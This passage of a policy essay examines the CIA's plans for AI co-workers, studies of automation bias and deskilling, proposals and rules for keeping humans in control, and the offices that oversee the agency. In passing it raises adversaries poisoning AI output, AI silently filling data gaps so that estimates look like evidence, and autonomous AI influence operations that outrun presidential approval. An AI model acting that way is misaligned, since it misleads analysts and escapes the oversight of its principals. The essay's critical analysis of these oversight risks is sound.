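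They describe three phases. In the first, AI automates repetitive tasks, and officers oversee the systems and verify their output instead of processing data by hand. Ellis's AI co-workers would fit in this phase. In the second, AI becomes a collaborator that combines sources and creates new data to fill gaps, while officers guide the hypotheses. In the third, AI monitors world events, develops strategies, and "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities to influence adversarial behavior", while people concentrate on oversight, ethics, strategy and final decisions.

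A shared strategy and human oversight would guide the "self-directed" teams, but each could act within its mission without passing decisions up to a superior. The idea comes from General Stanley McChrystal's "team of teams", a method for letting small military units react quickly. McChrystal's teams were made up of people, whereas in a team of two officers and 20 AI agents, a team decision could be one that an agent made and nobody objected to.

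The proposal also doesn't explain how people can make the final decisions if software exploits opportunities autonomously. The gap matters legally as well, because the president has to approve each covert action in a written finding. A program that detected a quarrel between two admirals and planted a story to make it worse might be carrying out covert action that the president hadn't approved.

Creating data to fill gaps is a particular problem in analysis. Statisticians routinely estimate missing values, which is fine if they label the estimates. But if no satellite photographed the barracks on Tuesday, and the platform filled in "no troops" because Monday and Wednesday looked quiet, without labeling it an estimate, it would look to the analyst like collected evidence.

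Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, accepts AI that improves sourcing or tests assumptions, but objects that the plan blurs the line between informing policy and promoting it. Directive 203 forbids shaping analysis for advocacy. The CIA has always influenced foreign events as well as analysing them, but its officers have mostly done the two jobs separately. A team that had spent a year trying to deter a navy from landing would be a poor judge of whether the navy had been deterred.

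Grunspan and colleagues admit that their ideas depend on substantial advances in AI. Their article reports no experiment and gives no costs or dates. AI has advanced a great deal in the year since the article was published, so the technical obstacles are probably smaller than they assumed, but the questions about who makes the important decisions remain open.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to SCSP, a panel at Ellis's summit called it a significant concern, especially when an adversary may have poisoned the output. Nobody has published an experiment on automation bias in CIA analysts, so the best evidence comes from other professions.

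Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists sorted breast scans into standard risk categories with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten scans were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of scans the radiologists categorized correctly.

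| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the scans that came with wrong suggestions. The study had no group working without suggestions, so some of those errors might have happened anyway.

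In a more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for those who received sound advice. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically, and none had to follow the advice.

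In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. People who had to correct wrong suggestions accepted more of them than people who only had to flag them. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, and paying for accuracy had no consistent effect. For the CIA, this suggests letting reviewers reject a sentence with one click and having someone else correct it.

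*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, found a more complicated pattern in an experiment on a national security task. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and let them change their answers after seeing advice. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If this holds at the CIA, over-reliance could get worse in the months after the AI co-workers arrive, as analysts go from knowing nothing about them to knowing a little.

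These results probably apply to analysts too, though the size of the effect probably differs. It could be smaller because analysts learn from their first week that sources lie, and several colleagues review an important paper, whereas the doctors worked alone. The researchers also planted far more errors than a good model makes today. But the effect could be larger because analysts get less practice at noticing when the tool is wrong. A radiologist eventually finds out whether the patient had cancer, while an analyst may never learn what the navy intended. Deadlines also make errors easier to miss, and analysts have good reason to trust an AI co-worker that is right 98% of the time, even when it is wrong.

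### Losing skills, and never learning them

An analyst who relies on the tool for years may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics in a trial of AI for colonoscopy, in which a camera searches the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers only the examinations that the 19 doctors, all highly experienced, carried out without AI. The doctors found growths in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

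The researchers did not assign patients at random, so changes in workload or in the patients may explain part of the drop. A fall of six percentage points within months would still be alarming. An analyst's skills are broader than spotting a shape on a screen and might fade more slowly, but their loss would be harder to measure.

Junior analysts might never acquire the skills in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. They all then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 50%, and the others scored 67%. The assistant saved about two minutes, a difference small enough to be chance. Programmers who asked it to explain things learned much more than those who had it write the code.

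Debora Pfaff, whose article on generative AI in the CIA's journal stressed sense-making, has a similar fear about the agency. Junior analysts learn judgment by arguing with mentors over drafts, and she expects AI co-authorship to reduce that back-and-forth. The agency hopes AI will instead leave more time for mentoring, which SCSP's account of the speech lists as a benefit. Both could happen, because senior analysts may have more time to teach but no flawed first drafts to discuss if the AI co-worker has already fixed them.

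One remedy is for juniors to write some papers unaided, just as pilots practise flying by hand. If drafting with AI saves 144 minutes a paper, as in the earlier example of a six-hour paper, a junior who wrote ten papers a year without it would spend only 24 extra hours, or three working days. This would also give managers an idea of what the analyst can do alone.

The ten-year plan makes this more urgent. The officers who will supervise teams of AI agents in 2036 are junior now, and they will have to recognise bad analysis after years of doing little analysis themselves.

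### Delegation, and five proposals for keeping control

Martin points out that policymakers delegate work they can't do themselves, in order to reduce uncertainty and gain a competitive advantage. The same applies inside the CIA, where an analyst can reasonably delegate to software because nobody can read 10,000 reports a day.

The official who receives the port paper can phone the analyst, ask why a landing is unlikely, and remember next time whether the answer was good. That call is much less useful if the analyst delegated the judgment to an agent, which passed parts of it to other agents. An analyst who delegates the reading can still answer for the paper, but it's much harder to do so when someone or something else reached the conclusion.

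Pfaff makes five sensible recommendations for keeping people in charge, but they differ a lot in the resources they require and how much they are likely to help.

**Each paper should carry a label that lists what AI contributed and describes the prompts.** Adding the label would take almost no work because the platform's log already contains this information. Readers will ignore the words "produced with AI assistance" once they appear on every paper, so a label that shows whether AI edited the text or proposed a key judgment would be more useful. An agent's work may involve hundreds of prompts, too many for an official with ten minutes to read, so the full record should go to reviewers.

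**The CIA should protect dissent and alternative analysis.** This takes analysts' time. If a second analyst spent two hours forming an independent view before seeing each of the 300 monthly drafts in the example, the office would need almost four extra people. Doing it for only the 20 most important papers would take 40 hours a month, which an office could manage. Real disagreement is also worth more than having someone play devil's advocate. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth et al., 2001) found that groups thought of more original solutions when a member truly disagreed than when someone played that role.

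The agency could **use several models** to check each draft, which costs little once it has tested and installed them. Disagreement between the models warns of a possible problem, but their agreement is only weak reassurance because models from different companies share many errors. Of the five measures, this does the least to keep decisions with people, who could end up accepting whichever answer most of the models give.

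**The CIA should train analysts in the limits of AI.** A 20-hour course for 1,000 analysts would take about ten person-years. The doctors in Qazi's trial had taken such a course, and flawed AI advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but lectures alone won't be enough. Practice on real mistakes from the agency's own tools would probably work better, because analysts would learn what those mistakes look like.

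To audit the results, Pfaff wants logs, validation steps, and reviews of cases where an AI-derived judgment led to a mistake. The Cipher Brief's article on life after the intelligence cycle goes further, proposing a searchable record of the hypotheses and source biases an analyst considered, which a finished paper leaves out. Reading these records would take more effort than storing them. Analysts may also stop asking odd questions if they know that managers can read even their half-formed ones.

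Audits should get funding first, mainly because the other measures can't improve without them. An office can't tell whether training or labels made any difference if it doesn't know what share of serious errors its reviewers catch. Dissent on the most important papers should come next, since it's the only proposal that guarantees a person has thought the question through without AI.

### The risk of waiting

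Ratcliffe would probably worry that all this would be another slow process. He has complained that the CIA's culture too often put "process over speed", and told his audience in June that the agency would not "make perfect the enemy of good" or wait until new technology was free of risk. Brigadier David Elsen, an intelligence officer at the US military command for the Indo-Pacific, told the April summit that failing to adopt AI carries more risk than adopting it, though the published account gives no figures for either risk.

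The argument is stronger than critics of AI sometimes admit. In the earlier triage example, analysts using keyword searches found 15 of the day's 20 important reports, and the tool found 19. If those numbers were real, the agency would miss four more important reports for each day it delayed. Human analysts also make mistakes, skip caveats and get too attached to their own theories, so papers written with AI should be judged against the ones the CIA produces now.

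The argument for speed is stronger for some tasks than others. Ratcliffe's best example is the capture of Maduro, for which he said the window was only minutes long. That leaves no time for a review meeting, so an officer might reasonably act on a machine's alert. The port paper concerns something that may happen weeks from now, and taking two more hours for independent thought would do almost no harm. Few of Pfaff's proposals require anyone to wait. The CIA could give every analyst the editing tool tomorrow, start auditing the same day, and wait to let AI draft key judgments until it knew how well reviewers catch the errors.

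Ratcliffe also promised course correction, but the agency can only correct problems it notices. If its analysts stopped disagreeing with their software, that would be harder to notice than a crash and might go undetected for years.

### The rules in December 2026

The most detailed public rules are in ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive that covers all the intelligence agencies. Agency staff remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis and decisions based on AI, and must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace its findings "when appropriate". Pfaff's labels are already partly compulsory, because recipients must be told when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for instance by a watermark, unless operations, sources or security prevent it.

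The directive also requires each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, keep an inventory of its AI uses, audit its AI periodically, and take complaints, anonymously if appropriate. But an agency can waive the minimum safeguards for managing risk without ODNI's approval, as long as it reports the waiver to ODNI within three days. And although analysts have the right to reject a finding, an analyst with 300 drafts to clear may never use it.

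It isn't clear how much of this still applies. ODNI issued the directive on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office, and tied its safeguards to a national security memorandum from President Biden. On 5 June 2026 Trump rescinded that memorandum and its "associated guidance", replacing the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). ODNI has not publicly withdrawn Directive 505, so its own rules on accountability and audits presumably stand, but the Biden memorandum from which it took its list of minimum safeguards is no longer in force.

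The new memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster and holds their heads responsible for using it lawfully and without ideological bias. It set deadlines of 3 September for a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and 3 October for a training curriculum and standard testing methods. No public copy of the governance policy had appeared by early December, though parts of these documents may be secret. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

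Two former officials, Horowitz and Nguyen, are less critical in their separate assessments of the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Horowitz, who ran the aircraft experiment, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, and approves of making a human chain of command accountable. He says such a system works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and doubts that everyone trusts this White House to do so. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to write the accountability rules into law so that they last.

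Congress has already done some of this. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* reproduces the main statute, which requires minimum guidelines for monitoring models, auditing them and deciding when to retire them. An authorization act of 18 December 2025 added that every agency head must track the performance of the agency's AI, including its efficacy, safety and fairness. A president can't rescind these duties with a memorandum. But they don't include publishing the results, and the law's list of common uses for testing standards covers translation and recognising objects in images but not drafting key judgments.

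### Who can check

Several offices could examine whether people at the CIA still make the important decisions.

| Overseer | What it can inspect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CIA's chief AI officer | The agency's models, tests, audits and complaints | Works for the director who wants AI adopted quickly |
| ODNI's chief AI officer | Waivers, and the CIA's inventory of AI uses on request | Sees mostly what the CIA reports |
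| ODNI's civil liberties officer | Waivers, and risks to privacy and civil liberties | Has little to do with whether analysis is any good |
| CIA inspector general | Any employee and any record the work requires, including logs and drafts | The director can stop an inquiry to protect vital national security interests |
| House and Senate intelligence committees | Secret documents, testimony and budgets | Small staffs, who need to know what to ask for |

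The inspector general is best placed to find out what happens in practice. An inspector could check the logs for 50 published papers to see how long each reviewer had the draft, whether anyone opened the cited reports, and how often the analyst changed the proposed judgment. If the director blocks such an inquiry, the law requires the director to explain why to the intelligence committees within seven days.

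The congressional intelligence committees have more power but know less of the detail. The CIA must keep them "fully and currently informed" of its activities, and they can call Ellis to a closed hearing, demand test results, or withhold money for the AI co-workers until the CIA provides them. Their members are generalists with many other agencies to watch, so an inspector general's report would help them a great deal.

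Other lawmakers can do less, and those in the minority can't normally force an agency to answer questions. In October the senior minority members of two House committees asked for a closed briefing on the use of AI to inform military operations, including what records the government keeps, its contracts with suppliers and its cybersecurity (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). These are good questions for the CIA too, especially the one about records, because an inspector can't reconstruct a decision if somebody has deleted the log.

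Oversight also needs staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Nobody has published the equivalent figure for the CIA, and the GAO is unlikely to, because the CIA has maintained for decades that the GAO has no authority to audit its intelligence work.
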